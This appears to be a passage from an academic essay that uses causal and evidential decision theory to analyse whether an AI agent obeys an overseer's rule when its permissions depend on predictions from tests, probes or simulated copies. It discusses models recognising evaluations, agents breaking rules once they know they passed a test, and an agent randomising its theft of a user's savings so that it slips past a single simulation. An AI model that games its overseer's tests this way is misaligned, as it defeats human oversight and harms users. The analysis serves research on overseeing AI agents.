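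A model that can recognize a test when asked won't necessarily think about it unprompted. In tests designed to detect misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2–26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% in real use. According to a monitor, this reasoning also affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in simulated deployments. Blandfort and Pawar could not rule out a similar effect in their study, where some frontier models almost never misbehaved in the agent evaluations.

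Suppose a company tests each type of agent and grants wide permissions to those that comply. Every type that complies on real jobs also passes the test, but so does a share g of the types that break the rule on real jobs, because they recognize the test. The overseer's hit rates are then t = 1 and u = 1 − g, and the informativeness is 1 − g. In the database job, EDT recommends complying as long as g is below 90%. If g is 85%, EDT still recommends complying, even though the company is giving wide permissions to 85% of the types that will break its rule. But an agent that knows it would have passed the test already knows that it has the permissions, so EDT recommends breaking the rule.

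More realistic tests reduce the problem. When Williams and colleagues built tests from real conversations, GPT-5.2 showed signs of suspecting a test at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real use. Agents are harder to test this way because their work depends on files and servers that change as they act. In a separate experiment on coding agents, the researchers had a language model imitate the responses of the agents' tools. Another model, asked to pick the real run from a pair, at first chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, once the imitator had the original run, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

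## Prediction by running copies

The most realistic test of an agent is another run of the same model on the same job. In the database job, the overseer could give a copy the first half of the work, see whether it writes the justifications, and set the original's permissions accordingly. In a passage Neal quotes, David Lewis called simulation the predictive process "par excellence" and imagined a replica of himself facing a replica of his predicament. If the agent can't tell whether it is the replica or the original, even CDT can recommend complying.

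### Why software is easier to copy than people

A predictor that simulates a person to predict a difficult choice would have to measure their brain in great detail and model their surroundings. Neal points out that the choice could depend on whether the person happens to recall an old memory, or whether a pencil lead breaks during a calculation. Quantum physics rules out an exact copy, because nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state without disturbing it. Nobody knows whether a coarser copy would be enough. Neal suspects that simulations of some people would often choose differently from the people themselves.

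Engineers design digital computers to allow exact copying. Neal notes that if the agent's environment is also digital, a predictor can run a duplicate on a faster computer and learn what it chooses before the original begins. A company running a language model already has the weights and the text of the job. The environment is harder to reproduce. If the job is to correct a database, the copy needs a database to work on and servers that respond as the real ones would.

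Running copies also costs money. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) includes this cost in its model, so a player has to decide whether simulating another is worth the cost. Running a copy through the whole first half of the database job would take as much computation as the first half itself. The overseer could save some of that computation by stopping the copy at the first correction that lacks a justification.

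### Why a CDT agent might comply

Suppose the agent knows that the overseer predicts by running one copy, and that the copy and the original see exactly the same things. If the agent is the original, it gives up s by complying, and its choice cannot affect the permissions. If it is the copy, complying causes the overseer to grant the permissions, which are worth b to the original. The time a copy saves by breaking the rule is worth nothing, because a copy corrects no real records.

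Breaking the rule is therefore no longer better in every possible case, and a CDT agent has to weigh the cases by their probabilities. If q is its credence, or degree of belief, that it is the copy, complying is better when

q·b > (1 − q)·s,

which is the same as q > s/(b + s). In the database job this is 10/110, or 1/11. An agent that gives even a 10% chance to being the copy should comply. If it thinks the two possibilities equally likely, complying is better by 50 − 5 = 45.

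CDT's principles are unchanged here. The agent's choice might cause the prediction, so the agent can't be sure that it is in a Newcomb-like problem.

Neal works through the same argument for a person facing Newcomb's boxes. The participant has a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation and wants the real participant to get the money. Under CDT, taking one box is then better by $499,500, whatever the predictor's accuracy R, because R measures how often the two versions agree, and the effect of one version's choice doesn't depend on the other's. Under EDT, the advantage is $999,000 × R. With a nearly perfect predictor this is about twice the CDT figure, because under EDT taking one box is also evidence that the other version does the same.

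In a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. On this definition, a reliable predictor must be running a copy of you, and you can't know that you are not that copy. Neal (2006) gave a similar argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, and mentioned that the journal *Mind* had rejected his paper on the idea about twenty years earlier.

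Aaronson makes the stronger claim that accurate prediction always requires a copy. In his example, someone decides by counting the letters in a few words from a childhood memory, so a predictor who can forecast that choice must be able to forecast nearly everything else about the person. A commenter objected that forecasting one choice might require modelling only a small part of the brain. For AI agents, the evidence supports the commenter, because probes have forecast tool calls accurately without running a copy. An agent whose overseer uses such a probe has no reason to suspect that it is a copy.

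### Whether the agent could tell that it is the copy

An agent that notices a difference between real jobs and copied ones can revise its credence that it is the original. Suppose it starts with even odds and then sees a detail that is k times as common in real jobs as in copied ones. The odds that it is the original are now k to 1, so CDT recommends complying only if k is below b/s, which is 10 in the database job.

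Ordinary tests would fall well short of this standard. GPT-5.2 distinguished transcripts of conventional tests from those of real use so reliably that, if it judged itself to be in real use, the odds that it was right would be at least 86 to 1. A test that ran a copy on a duplicate of the real database would be much harder to recognize, but a single missing server might reveal it.

The agent must also not remember being tested. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models the simulated and real decisions as indistinguishable to the agent, which requires the agent to forget any earlier simulation. It compares an agent that can tell the difference to the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests. A language model starts each run without memories of its other runs unless someone supplies them, so an overseer doesn't have to make it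 forget.

An agent may not know how the overseer makes predictions. Neal sets aside the case of a participant who only suspects a simulation, but an AI agent could easily be in that position. Suppose it assigns probability c to the overseer having run one copy, and 1 − c to there being no copy. The credence it should give to being the copy depends on how one resolves the disputed Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes either once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and can't remember any earlier waking. The answer Neal defends in his 2006 paper corresponds to a credence of c/(1 + c), and the rival answer to c/2. CDT then recommends complying if c is above 10% on the first answer, or about 18% on the second. Comparing policies in advance also gives the 10% threshold, since always complying loses 10 for certain and gains 100 with probability c.

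### What the copy cares about

The argument fails if the copy doesn't care what happens to the original. Neal says such a participant should decide as if they were the original, because their choice matters to them only if they are. CDT would then recommend taking both boxes again, and EDT would recommend taking one.

Neal finds this indifference unrealistic in a person, and perhaps incoherent. People change from minute to minute, so someone who doesn't care about a near-identical version of themselves would seem to have no reason to care about their own future either. Aaronson assumes that the simulated person wants to maximize the real person's earnings. Neal adds in a 2006 paper that sympathy isn't needed if the participant had always meant to give the money to charity.

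The agent in the database job is like the charitable participant. It wants corrected records and doesn't care which run corrects them. An agent that wanted only a high score on its own run would have no such reason to help the original, and under CDT it would break the rule. An agent's goals may depend on its training, so Neal's point about people may not apply to AI.

The difference matters most when one test decides the permissions of many agents. Suppose an overseer runs one copy and applies the result to 1,000 identical jobs. An agent that can't tell which run it is should assign a credence of only 1/1,001 to being the copy, far below 1/11. But if it is the copy, its choice affects the permissions for all 1,000 jobs. Under CDT, an agent that values the records in all these jobs should still comply, because the expected gain is about 100 and the expected loss about 10. An agent that counts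 the benefit from only one job should break the rule.

### Whether the copy decides the outcome

An overseer might treat the copy's behaviour as one piece of evidence among several. If the copy's compliance raises the chance of permissions by r, the CDT condition becomes q·r·b > (1 − q)·s. If the agent in the database job is equally likely to be the copy or the original, r must exceed ten percentage points. EDT requires the same amount of informativeness when the agent knows it is the original, but r measures a causal effect.

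Occasional mistakes therefore weaken the argument only slightly. Neal's 2006 paper allows for a careless assistant who sometimes fills the boxes wrongly after an accurate simulation. But if an overseer relied almost entirely on a probe and ran a copy only for its records, a CDT agent would have no reason to comply.

### Whether the human answer applies to AI

Neal doubts that his answer for people carries over to AI agents. He asks whether two computers running the same program in identical artificial environments would produce two conscious beings or only one. If two, he asks whether a single computer that performs every operation twice, to catch hardware errors, would also produce two. If one, it is unclear whether a barely visible difference in a colour would make them separate. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) raise a related question in *Embedded Agency* about two robots with the same source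 code and experiences. A robot might think it controls both robots or only one, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself.

In the database job, complying is better whichever answer the agent accepts, but the size of the advantage differs. If the agent takes itself to be one of two runs, complying is better by 45. If it thinks it controls both runs, complying is better by b − s, which is 90.

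Consciousness also matters less here than it does for people. Someone who believes that simulations have no inner life can infer from their own experience that they aren't one. An AI agent can't make that inference, because the copy and the original perform the same computation on the same kind of hardware. The CDT argument requires only a real chance that the overseer will use this run's output to set the permissions. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) similarly uses "AI agent" loosely, without a theory of agency, and assumes only that the agent can act, that running its computation simulates it faithfully, and that it can't distinguish a good simulation from reality.

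### Several copies

One run may not be typical, so an overseer might run several copies and follow the majority. Neal analyses a predictor who runs three simulations of a participant, when every version independently takes one box with probability p. A majority of the simulations take one box with probability 3p² − 2p³, so the real participant expects

1,000,000(3p² − 2p³) + 1,000(1 − p) dollars.

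The expected payoff is highest at p ≈ 0.99983, where it exceeds the million from always taking one box by eight cents. The gain arises because a single two-boxer among the simulations doesn't change the majority, while the real participant gets an extra $1,000 whenever they draw two boxes. In the database job, the same calculation gives a best compliance rate of 98.3%, which yields about 84 more corrected records than the 100,000 from always complying. With only one copy, the expected payoff in thousands of records is 100p + 10(1 − p), so always complying is best.

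Neal shows that a participant has no reason to move away from this mixed policy while deliberating. A simulated participant's choice matters only if the other two simulations split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Since three of the four versions are simulations, CDT favours complying in the database job when

(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × 100 > (1/4) × 10.

This holds when p is between about 1.7% and 98.3%. Above that range, the copies agree so reliably that one more vote adds almost nothing, so the agent does better to save the 10.

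Below 1.7%, the formula leads to a much worse outcome. An agent that expects its copies to break the rule can't change the majority by complying, so under CDT it should break the rule too. If every version reasons this way, the original ends with 10. Breaking the rule is then what Tewolde and colleagues call a CDT equilibrium, a policy the agent can't improve on by changing a single choice while the policy stays the same everywhere else. They show that such an equilibrium can be far worse than the best policy. An overseer who replaces one copy with three may therefore get a more reliable forecast but give a CDT agent a weaker reason to comply.

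Randomizing can be much more valuable if the agent profits from misbehaving only after it has passed the test. In an example from *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025), an AI agent handles a user's savings and values investing them at 1 and stealing them at 3. The user first simulates the agent once. If the agent steals in the simulation, it never gets the savings and receives 0. If it steals with probability x each time, its expected payoff is (1 − x)(1 + 2x). Its best policy is to steal with probability 1/4, which gives an expected payoff of 9/8. It would then pass the simulation and rob the user in about 19% of cases.

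A second simulation would remove this incentive, because the expected payoff becomes (1 − x)²(1 + 2x), which is highest when the agent never steals. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study such an arrangement for an overseer who can neither punish the AI nor restrict its options. Hidden tests can screen out a misaligned AI before deployment and discipline it afterwards, because it never knows whether the current task is real. Tewolde and colleagues add that if an agent has any fixed chance of misbehaving in each run, its chance of escaping notice falls exponentially with the number of simulations.

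### What random sampling does to the evidence

Now suppose the agent knows it is the original, perhaps because it can see a server that no copy could reach. CDT again recommends breaking the rule. EDT's recommendation depends on how much the agent's choice reveals about what the copy did.

Two language-model runs with the same weights and the same prompt have the same probability of complying, p, but they can choose differently because each draws its words at random. If the agent knows that p is 90%, the copy complied with probability 90% whichever choice the original makes. The informativeness is therefore 0, so EDT recommends breaking the rule even though the overseer ran a perfect copy.

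Evidence arises only if the agent is uncertain about p. Let m be the mean of its beliefs about p, and Var(p) their variance. The probability that the copy complied is then

- m + Var(p)/m if the original complies
- m − Var(p)/(1 − m) if the original breaks the rule.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

informativeness = Var(p)/(m(1 − m)).

This result is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that the two runs sample their words independently. It matches Hoang's formula for an overseer who grants permissions by tossing a biased coin, because a single run of a copy works like one toss of a coin with bias p.

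The table applies the formula to the database job. The last column shows how much better complying is than breaking the rule under EDT.

| What the agent believes about p | Informativeness | Advantage of complying |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 90% | 0 | −10 |
| 85% or 95%, equally likely | 0.03 | −7 |
| 80% or 100%, equally likely | 0.11 | +1 |
| Any value from 0% to 100%, equally likely | 0.33 | +23 |
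| 0% or 100%, equally likely | 1 | +90 |

For an agent with no idea of its own tendencies, as in the fourth row, the informativeness is 1/3, well above the 0.1 that EDT requires. But experience quickly reduces it. Neal considers beliefs equivalent to having seen 2a earlier choices, half of each kind, and the informativeness is then 1/(2a + 1). This falls to the level EDT requires after nine such choices in the database job, and after about 1,000 with Newcomb's original sums. An agent with a record of even a few dozen similar jobs might learn almost nothing from its own choice.

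More copies make the choice more informative. For an agent that considers every value of p equally likely, the informativeness rises from 0.33 with one copy to 0.40 with a majority of three, and it approaches 0.50 as more copies are added. The remaining uncertainty comes from the original's random draws, which no number of copies can reveal.

An overseer can remove that uncertainty by controlling the randomness. If both runs always take the most probable token, p is either 0% or 100%, as in the table's last row. The overseer could also reuse the original's random draws in the copy, since software usually generates them from a stored starting number. The two runs would then make the same choice, and informativeness would be 1 even if the agent knew p exactly.

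Sampling does not affect the CDT argument in the same way. If the agent can't tell whether it is the copy, complying might still cause the permissions to be granted. If it gives even odds to being the copy, complying is still better by 45, whether or not the agent knows p.

Choosing at random also doesn't avoid the problem if the agent can set p itself. Aaronson considers someone who decides by tossing a coin, and a predictor who fills the box with the same probability that the person takes one box. In the database job, the expected payoff is 100p + 10(1 − p), which is highest when the agent always complies. Neal notes that EDT recommends p = 1 in such a case and CDT recommends p = 0. The agent's choice of policy can still be evidence about the copy even though the outcome of a draw may not be, and this distinction is central to FDT.

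### How often repeated runs agree

Several studies gave models the same prompt more than once and compared the choices. Agreement was high on dilemmas with two clear options. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested three frontier models on clinical decisions, with ten trials of each case and normal random sampling. Only 3% of repeated trials departed from the model's usual choice. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), models' repeated judgments about who was at fault in everyday conflicts differed 4–13% of the time, mostly in ambiguous cases.

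Runs agreed less often when the task was harder or offered more options. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran eight frontier models five times on each of several thousand prompts about nuclear policy. On the escalation prompts, which offered five responses from no escalation to nuclear use, all five runs agreed 43% of the time, and at least four agreed 67% of the time. The researchers shuffled the order of the options before each run, so some of the disagreement may come from the reordering rather than from sampling.

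A high rate of agreement isn't the same as strong evidence. Suppose an agent complies in 95% of runs on every job. Two of its runs agree 90.5% of the time, but the informativeness is zero, because p never varies. For a choice between two options, if D is the share of pairs that disagree, averaged over the jobs an agent can't tell apart, then

informativeness = 1 − D/(2m(1 − m)).

If D is 7%, the informativeness is 0.86 when agents comply half the time but only 0.26 when they comply 95% of the time.

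One experiment allows a direct estimate of informativeness. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had AI agents analyse simulated financial data and decide whether returns were predictable, with three runs on each of 40 samples. Pairs of runs on the same sample disagreed 12% of the time for a model called Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. Differences between runs on the same sample accounted for 26%, 41% and 46% of the variance in their decisions. The rest came from differences between samples. That share equals Var(p)/(m(1 − m)), so informativeness is 0.74 for Opus, 0.59 for Sol and 0.54 for Terra. Even Terra's value is far above the database job's threshold of 0.1.

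Those values apply to an agent that doesn't know how its model tends to respond to the sample in front of it. An agent that saw the data clearly favored one conclusion might already guess what its copy had concluded. The estimates also come from a small exploratory analysis of a task in which nothing depended on a prediction.

### When the copy's prompt is slightly different

If an overseer can't give the copy exactly the same input, the copy has its own probability of complying, p′. The informativeness is then Cov(p, p′)/(m(1 − m)), where the covariance measures how much the two probabilities rise and fall together. The different input doesn't weaken the evidence if it makes every copy slightly more compliant, but it can make the evidence worthless if it affects different jobs in unrelated ways.

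Rewording alone often has little effect. In the clinical study, paraphrasing changed fewer than 9% of decisions, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 3% that changed with identical prompts. In the study of everyday conflicts, surface changes altered 7.5% of judgments, which is within the models' ordinary inconsistency, but telling the same story from another point of view altered 24.3%.

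*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found a larger contrast when it described the same odds as possible gains or as possible losses. Repeated runs with the same description disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, while runs with different descriptions disagreed in 34.3%. For a yes-or-no choice in which both answers were equally common under either description, informativeness would be 0.86 with identical wording and 0.31 with changed wording.

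*DelegationBench* (2026) is closer to the database job because it tests whether an agent acts at once or asks first. Across ten models, those that more often made the same decision in all five trials also tended to shift less when the researchers changed how they asked for it (correlation −0.73). An overseer could therefore rerun the original prompt to estimate roughly whether a slightly altered copy will still be informative.

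## The dispute between the causal and the evidential answer

Suppose an agent on the database job knows that it isn't a copy and that its overseer has made a secret prediction that is 99% likely to be right. EDT recommends complying, which has an expected value of 99, compared with 11 for breaking the rule. If the prediction were only 70% likely to be right, EDT would still recommend complying, with expected values of 70 and 40. CDT recommends breaking the rule in both cases.

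### The dominance argument

The simplest argument for breaking the rule has four premises:

1. The overseer has already granted or withheld the permissions, and the agent's choice can't change that.
2. If the agent has the permissions, it gets 110 by breaking the rule and 100 by complying.
3. If it doesn't have them, it gets 10 by breaking the rule and nothing by complying.
4. If one option is better in every possible situation, and the choice doesn't cause the situation, a rational agent takes that option.

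Nozick illustrated the argument with a friend who can see into the opaque box from behind but may not speak. In the database job, this could be an engineer who can see the agent's permissions and wants as many corrected records as possible. Whatever she sees, she will hope the agent breaks the rule, and the agent can work this out without hearing from her.

The first three premises describe the job, so an evidential theorist has to reject the fourth. Both sides agree that dominance needs a restriction. If the overseer reads the logs before deciding on permissions, breaking the rule is still better by 10 whether or not the agent gets the permissions, but the agent would be foolish to break it. Causal theorists exclude this case because the choice affects whether the agent gets the permissions, while evidential theorists exclude every case in which the choice is evidence about whether it gets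 them. The engineer example doesn't help to decide between these restrictions, because she knows something the agent doesn't. If the agent knew it too, EDT would also recommend breaking the rule.

*Two-boxing is irrational* raises a different objection to the causal answer. An agent that has decided to break the rule under a 99% accurate overseer expects to end up with about 10. The paper argues that the agent can justify its choice only by the aim of getting more than it would have got by complying, and it rejects that aim as unintelligible. A causal theorist can reply that no other aim makes sense once the overseer has settled the permissions.

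None of the four premises involves accuracy, so the dominance argument is as strong at 70% as at 99%. But accepting it seems less harmful at 70%, because rule-breakers then average only 30 less than compliant agents, compared with 88 less at 99%. They also have a 30% chance of the best outcome, 110.

### The smoking lesion in two forms

Causal theorists support the fourth premise with the smoking lesion example, in which a lesion, not smoking, causes cancer. In Arif Ahmed's version, Susan would rather smoke whether or not she is going to get cancer. Neal knows of nobody who thinks she should abstain. If smoking is worth 10 to her and avoiding cancer is worth 100, her payoffs are the same as the agent's, with abstaining in place of complying.

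In the usual form of the example, the lesion makes Susan want to smoke. She can notice this craving before she decides, so by the tickle defence EDT also allows her to smoke. Neal wonders whether this is why people think she should. They may be reasoning causally and adding the defence afterwards to avoid mentioning causes.

Neal also describes a version in which the lesion affects how people decide. Everyone wants to smoke and knows the same facts, but people with the lesion tend to reason causally and smoke, while people without it tend to reason evidentially and abstain. Susan's desire to smoke therefore doesn't tell her whether she has the lesion, so EDT recommends abstaining if the correlation is strong enough. Neal thinks she should still smoke. He compares her to someone who notices that people who seem to reason well get cancer more often than those who seem to reason badly. It would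 be odd for that person to try to avoid cancer by reasoning badly.

Ahmed considers this second form absurd. He argues that a realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation. CDT and EDT give those people the same advice, so the lesion couldn't be working through their choice of theory. Neal replies that the objection disappears if everyone in the story knows about the correlation and knows that smoking doesn't cause cancer.

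An AI agent whose training shaped its reasoning is in a situation like the second form. Suppose training has taught some agents in the database job to reason causally and others evidentially, and the overseer can detect the difference. Training then affects both the agent's choice and its permissions, as the lesion affects both smoking and cancer. The situation would be like the first form if training had instead given the agent a noticeable dislike of writing justifications.

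This makes the example weaker support for breaking the rule than it first appears. Nearly everyone agrees that Susan should smoke in the first form, but EDT can recommend smoking there too. In the second form, an evidential theorist can say that she should abstain. With these payoffs, EDT recommends abstaining whenever smoking indicates a cancer risk more than ten percentage points higher, so it gives the same advice whether the correlation is like that of a 70% accurate overseer or a 99% accurate one.

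### The argument from full information

Pollock (2010), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, argues that asking how the predictor works leads to a form of causal decision theory. In the story Neal takes from him, the predictor relies on a gene with two variants, one associated with taking one box and the other with taking two. The argument goes as follows:

1. Someone who learns that they have the one-box variant knows that the million is there, and should take both boxes.
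2. Someone who learns that they have the two-box variant knows that the opaque box is empty, and should take both boxes.
3. If a person should make the same choice whatever they learn, they should make that choice without learning it.

Neal extends the argument to predictors who use many clues. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians who differ in diet, religion and reading. A predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps by using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Participants can't tell which of the many differences between the groups links their own choice to the prediction. But Neal thinks that if they knew the full causal story, whatever it was, they should clearly take both boxes. He concludes that they should take both even if they don't know the story. An AI agent could reason the same way about its training and what the overseer's probe detects.

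Ahmed rejects the third step. People's choice is a sign of what is in the box only until they learn which variant they have. After that they face a different problem, so a different choice can be rational. For the third step to rule this out, a choice's value as a sign would have to matter only when the choice is also a cause, and Ahmed says that assuming this would beg the question against EDT.

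This reply is consistent, and anyone who rejects the fourth premise of the dominance argument can make it. The full-information argument therefore adds an appeal to intuition rather than an independent reason. Neal suspects that people resist the argument because a realistic case has too many possible causal connections to picture. This could explain why one-boxers are mistaken, but only if there is another reason to think they are.

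The argument works equally well at 70% and 99% accuracy, provided the overseer predicts from such clues. Neal doesn't apply it to nearly perfect predictions, because he thinks they would require a simulation, which gives even a CDT reasoner a reason to take one box.

### Paying to learn the prediction

Pollock also considers a person who can pay $500 for a test that shows which variant they have. CDT recommends not paying, because the person should take both boxes whatever the result. Neal thinks that in the second form of the smoking lesion example, EDT would recommend paying a small sum to find out about the lesion, and would then recommend smoking whatever the answer. He finds this clearly irrational.

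Whether EDT recommends paying depends on what the payment indicates about the prediction. Suppose an agent on the database job gets an unexpected chance, after the overseer has made the prediction, to learn it for a fee of 2. Once it knows the prediction, both theories recommend breaking the rule. If the overseer predicted compliance for half of all agents, EDT gives these values:

| Option | Overseer right 99% of the time | Overseer right 70% of the time |
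|---|---|---|
| Comply without learning the prediction | 99 | 70 |
| Break the rule without learning it | 11 | 40 |
| Pay, if paying is as good a sign as complying | 107 | 78 |
| Pay, if paying is no sign either way | 58 | 58 |
| Pay, if paying is as bad a sign as breaking the rule | 9 | 38 |

Neal's lesion case corresponds to the third row. Only evidential reasoners would pay, and they are the people least likely to have the lesion, so paying is good news. In the database job, an evidential agent in this position would pay any fee below 10 to break the rule without the bad news that breaking it usually brings. A causal theorist will say that the agent could have broken the rule for free. An evidential theorist can repeat Ahmed's reply that the information changes the problem. Paying gains the agent 8 at either accuracy, so lower accuracy doesn't make the case less awkward for EDT.

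In the last row, the overseer has foreseen what the agent will do after learning the prediction, and EDT recommends paying not to learn it. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which people can look inside the opaque box for free but must pay to choose without looking. If the predictor is 90% reliable, an evidential reasoner would pay up to $799,000 not to look. In the database job, the maximum would be 88 with a 99% accurate overseer and 30 with a 70% accurate one.

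### The average-return argument

The best-known argument for complying is that compliant agents do better. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out a version by Ahmed and Huw Price. Applied to the database job, it runs:

1. Compliant agents get more on average than rule-breakers.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. Complying therefore foreseeably does better than breaking the rule.
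4. CDT therefore recommends the option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that complying is rational. The first premise is true whenever the overseer's accuracy is above 55%, though the average advantage falls from 88 at 99% accuracy to 30 at 70%.

Causal theorists usually accept the first premise but deny that it settles the question. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that taking both boxes is rational and that almost everyone who irrationally takes one box gets a million dollars. James Joyce, also a philosopher, explains that the two groups were offered different options. Joar Skalse puts figures on Joyce's reply in a comment on *Thoughts from a Two Boxer* (jaek, 2019). The EDT agent chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while the CDT agent chooses between nothing and $1,000. In the database job, agents with the permissions likewise have different options from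 agents without them.

On this view, compliant agents' advantage of 88 is the 98 they gain from being 98 percentage points more likely to have the permissions, minus the 10 they lose by complying. With a 70% accurate overseer, they gain 40 from the permissions and again lose 10. Joyce's point is easier to see at 70%, because many agents in each group have the same permissions as agents in the other. Among agents with the same permissions, rule-breakers always get 10 more than compliant agents.

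An evidential theorist can grant all this and point out that the agent doesn't know which options it has been offered. Its choice is evidence about which ones they are, and under EDT this evidence favours complying. Joyce's reply explains why compliant agents are richer, but it can't persuade someone who thinks that such evidence is a reason to act.

Wells defends Joyce's side with a simpler case. An observer puts a million dollars in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. If blue-eyed people happen to take one box and others take both, the one-boxers will be much richer, but only because of their eye colour. Higher average winnings therefore don't prove that a choice was rational. Wells notes that EDT also recommends taking both boxes here, because people know their own eye colour. This means the case isn't a counterexample to EDT.

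Neal's impersonal problem, where everyone gets the same prediction, shows more clearly how EDT differs from the average-return argument. Rule-breakers always get more than compliant agents, by 110 to 100 if everyone has the permissions and by 10 to 0 if no one does. EDT can still recommend complying, because each agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the majority does. To keep the average-return argument, an evidential theorist would have to compare agents across many populations. If each population is equally likely to have a compliance rate of 70% or 30%, compliant agents would average 70 across all populations and rule-breakers 40, even though rule-breakers do better within each one.

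### Cases where evidential reasoners do worse

David Lewis, who thought taking both boxes was rational, looked for a case where causal theorists could ask evidential theorists why they weren't rich, but he couldn't find one. Wells offers one in which nobody gets a better opportunity than anyone else. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent must take the box, but can choose whether to take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying doesn't change what is inside.

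A predictor then forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box, and operates a light:

- The light is always on if the box holds the cheque and the forecast is that the agent won't pay.
- It is always off if the box holds the bill and the forecast is that the agent will pay.
- Otherwise, a second coin toss decides.

The agent can look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is nearly perfect, an EDT agent that sees the light will pay for the box whether the light is on or off, because paying makes the cheque seem more likely. It knows this in advance and doesn't want to waste $3,000, so it pays $2,000 not to look. It then loses $1,000 on average, while a CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

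This result depends on very accurate prediction. Wells's calculation uses a 99% reliable predictor. With his payoffs, an EDT agent that saw the light would pay for the box only if the predictor was right more than about 97% of the time. At 70%, it would look at the light and take the box for free, as a CDT agent would. If the price of the box were reduced to $1,000, the agent would pay to avoid looking even at 70%, though the fee would be smaller.

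Ahmed objects that the comparison is unfair because the agents start with different beliefs about what they will do later. Weatherson replies that agents in Newcomb's problem also have different expectations, since a one-boxer expects a full box and a two-boxer expects an empty one. If different expectations make the comparison unfair, Ahmed can't use average returns against CDT either.

Weatherson also gives an example that avoids Ahmed's objection. An agent sees the result of a coin toss and sends a public signal, and a predictor then tries to guess the result. An EDT agent averages 42 points, while an agent following Dmitri Gallow's causal theory averages 127. The agents have the same beliefs at the point where their choices differ. Most of the causal agent's advantage comes from a prize of 400 points that it sometimes wins when the coin lands heads. If that prize were worth less than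 60, the EDT agent would do better on average, but neither agent would change its choices. Weatherson concludes that evidential theorists can't consistently rely on average returns.

### How a CDT agent can be led to lose money

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent gets a worse offer but never gives up money it could have kept. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case where a CDT agent voluntarily gives up money, so Joyce's reply doesn't apply there.

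A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may purchase one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. Both believe that the prediction is right with probability 75%. Whichever box the buyer takes, there is only a 25% chance that it contains the $3, so the buyer loses 25 cents on average:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

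EDT recommends buying neither box. A CDT buyer treats the contents as unaffected by the choice. The seller can't have predicted that the buyer would take both boxes, so at least one must contain $3. The buyer must therefore think that one of them has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. Under CDT, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends buying it. After paying, the buyer takes the purchase as evidence and concludes that the box is probably empty.

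Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier decision. The day before the sale, after making the prediction, the seller offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A CDT buyer expects to buy a box the next day and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays. It loses $0.20 for certain, though it could have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

At 70% accuracy, the buyer's average loss on the sale falls to $0.10, and he would pay at most that much to cancel. At 99%, the loss is $0.97. With $3 in the boxes, the seller makes a profit only if her accuracy is above two-thirds, but she can profit at any accuracy above one-half by putting in less. If her accuracy is 1/2 + ε, she must put in between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε), which at 60% accuracy means between $2 and $2.50.

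A causal theorist might say that a CDT buyer would be too unpredictable for the seller to exploit. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that most people aren't that unpredictable. One online rock-paper-scissors program won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer were a deterministic program, a seller with its source code could predict it perfectly.

The buyer could choose between the boxes at random, but standard CDT never requires this. The seller could also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if she saw one. An AI agent would be in a particularly weak position, because whoever runs it can control its random draws.

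Some causal theorists might reply that their theory isn't meant for such cases, so its performance in them shouldn't count against it. This reply is hard to accept because the sale closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show the theory's merits.

Another defence is that a rational agent's plans can change over time. Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends committing to one box, and afterwards it recommends taking both. EDT's advice changes in a similar way when people see into the boxes. But in both cases something relevant happens between the two decisions. The seller, by contrast, has already made her prediction before she offers to cancel the sale, and nothing relevant happens between that offer and the sale.

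Changing CDT is more promising, though not every change works. One proposal requires the agent to choose an option that still looks best once the agent knows it will choose it. None of the buyer's three options passes this test. If the buyer expects to buy one box, the other looks better, and if it expects to buy neither, both look full, so buying one looks better. Another proposal has the agent settle on a policy before its first decision. This stops the buyer from paying to cancel the sale, but it doesn't prevent the loss when the sale is the only decision.

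A third proposal lets the buyer consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. The first box is probably empty under one set, and the second is probably empty under another, so the buyer takes neither. An agent using this version of CDT would still break the rule in the database job, because breaking it is better by 10 whatever the probabilities.

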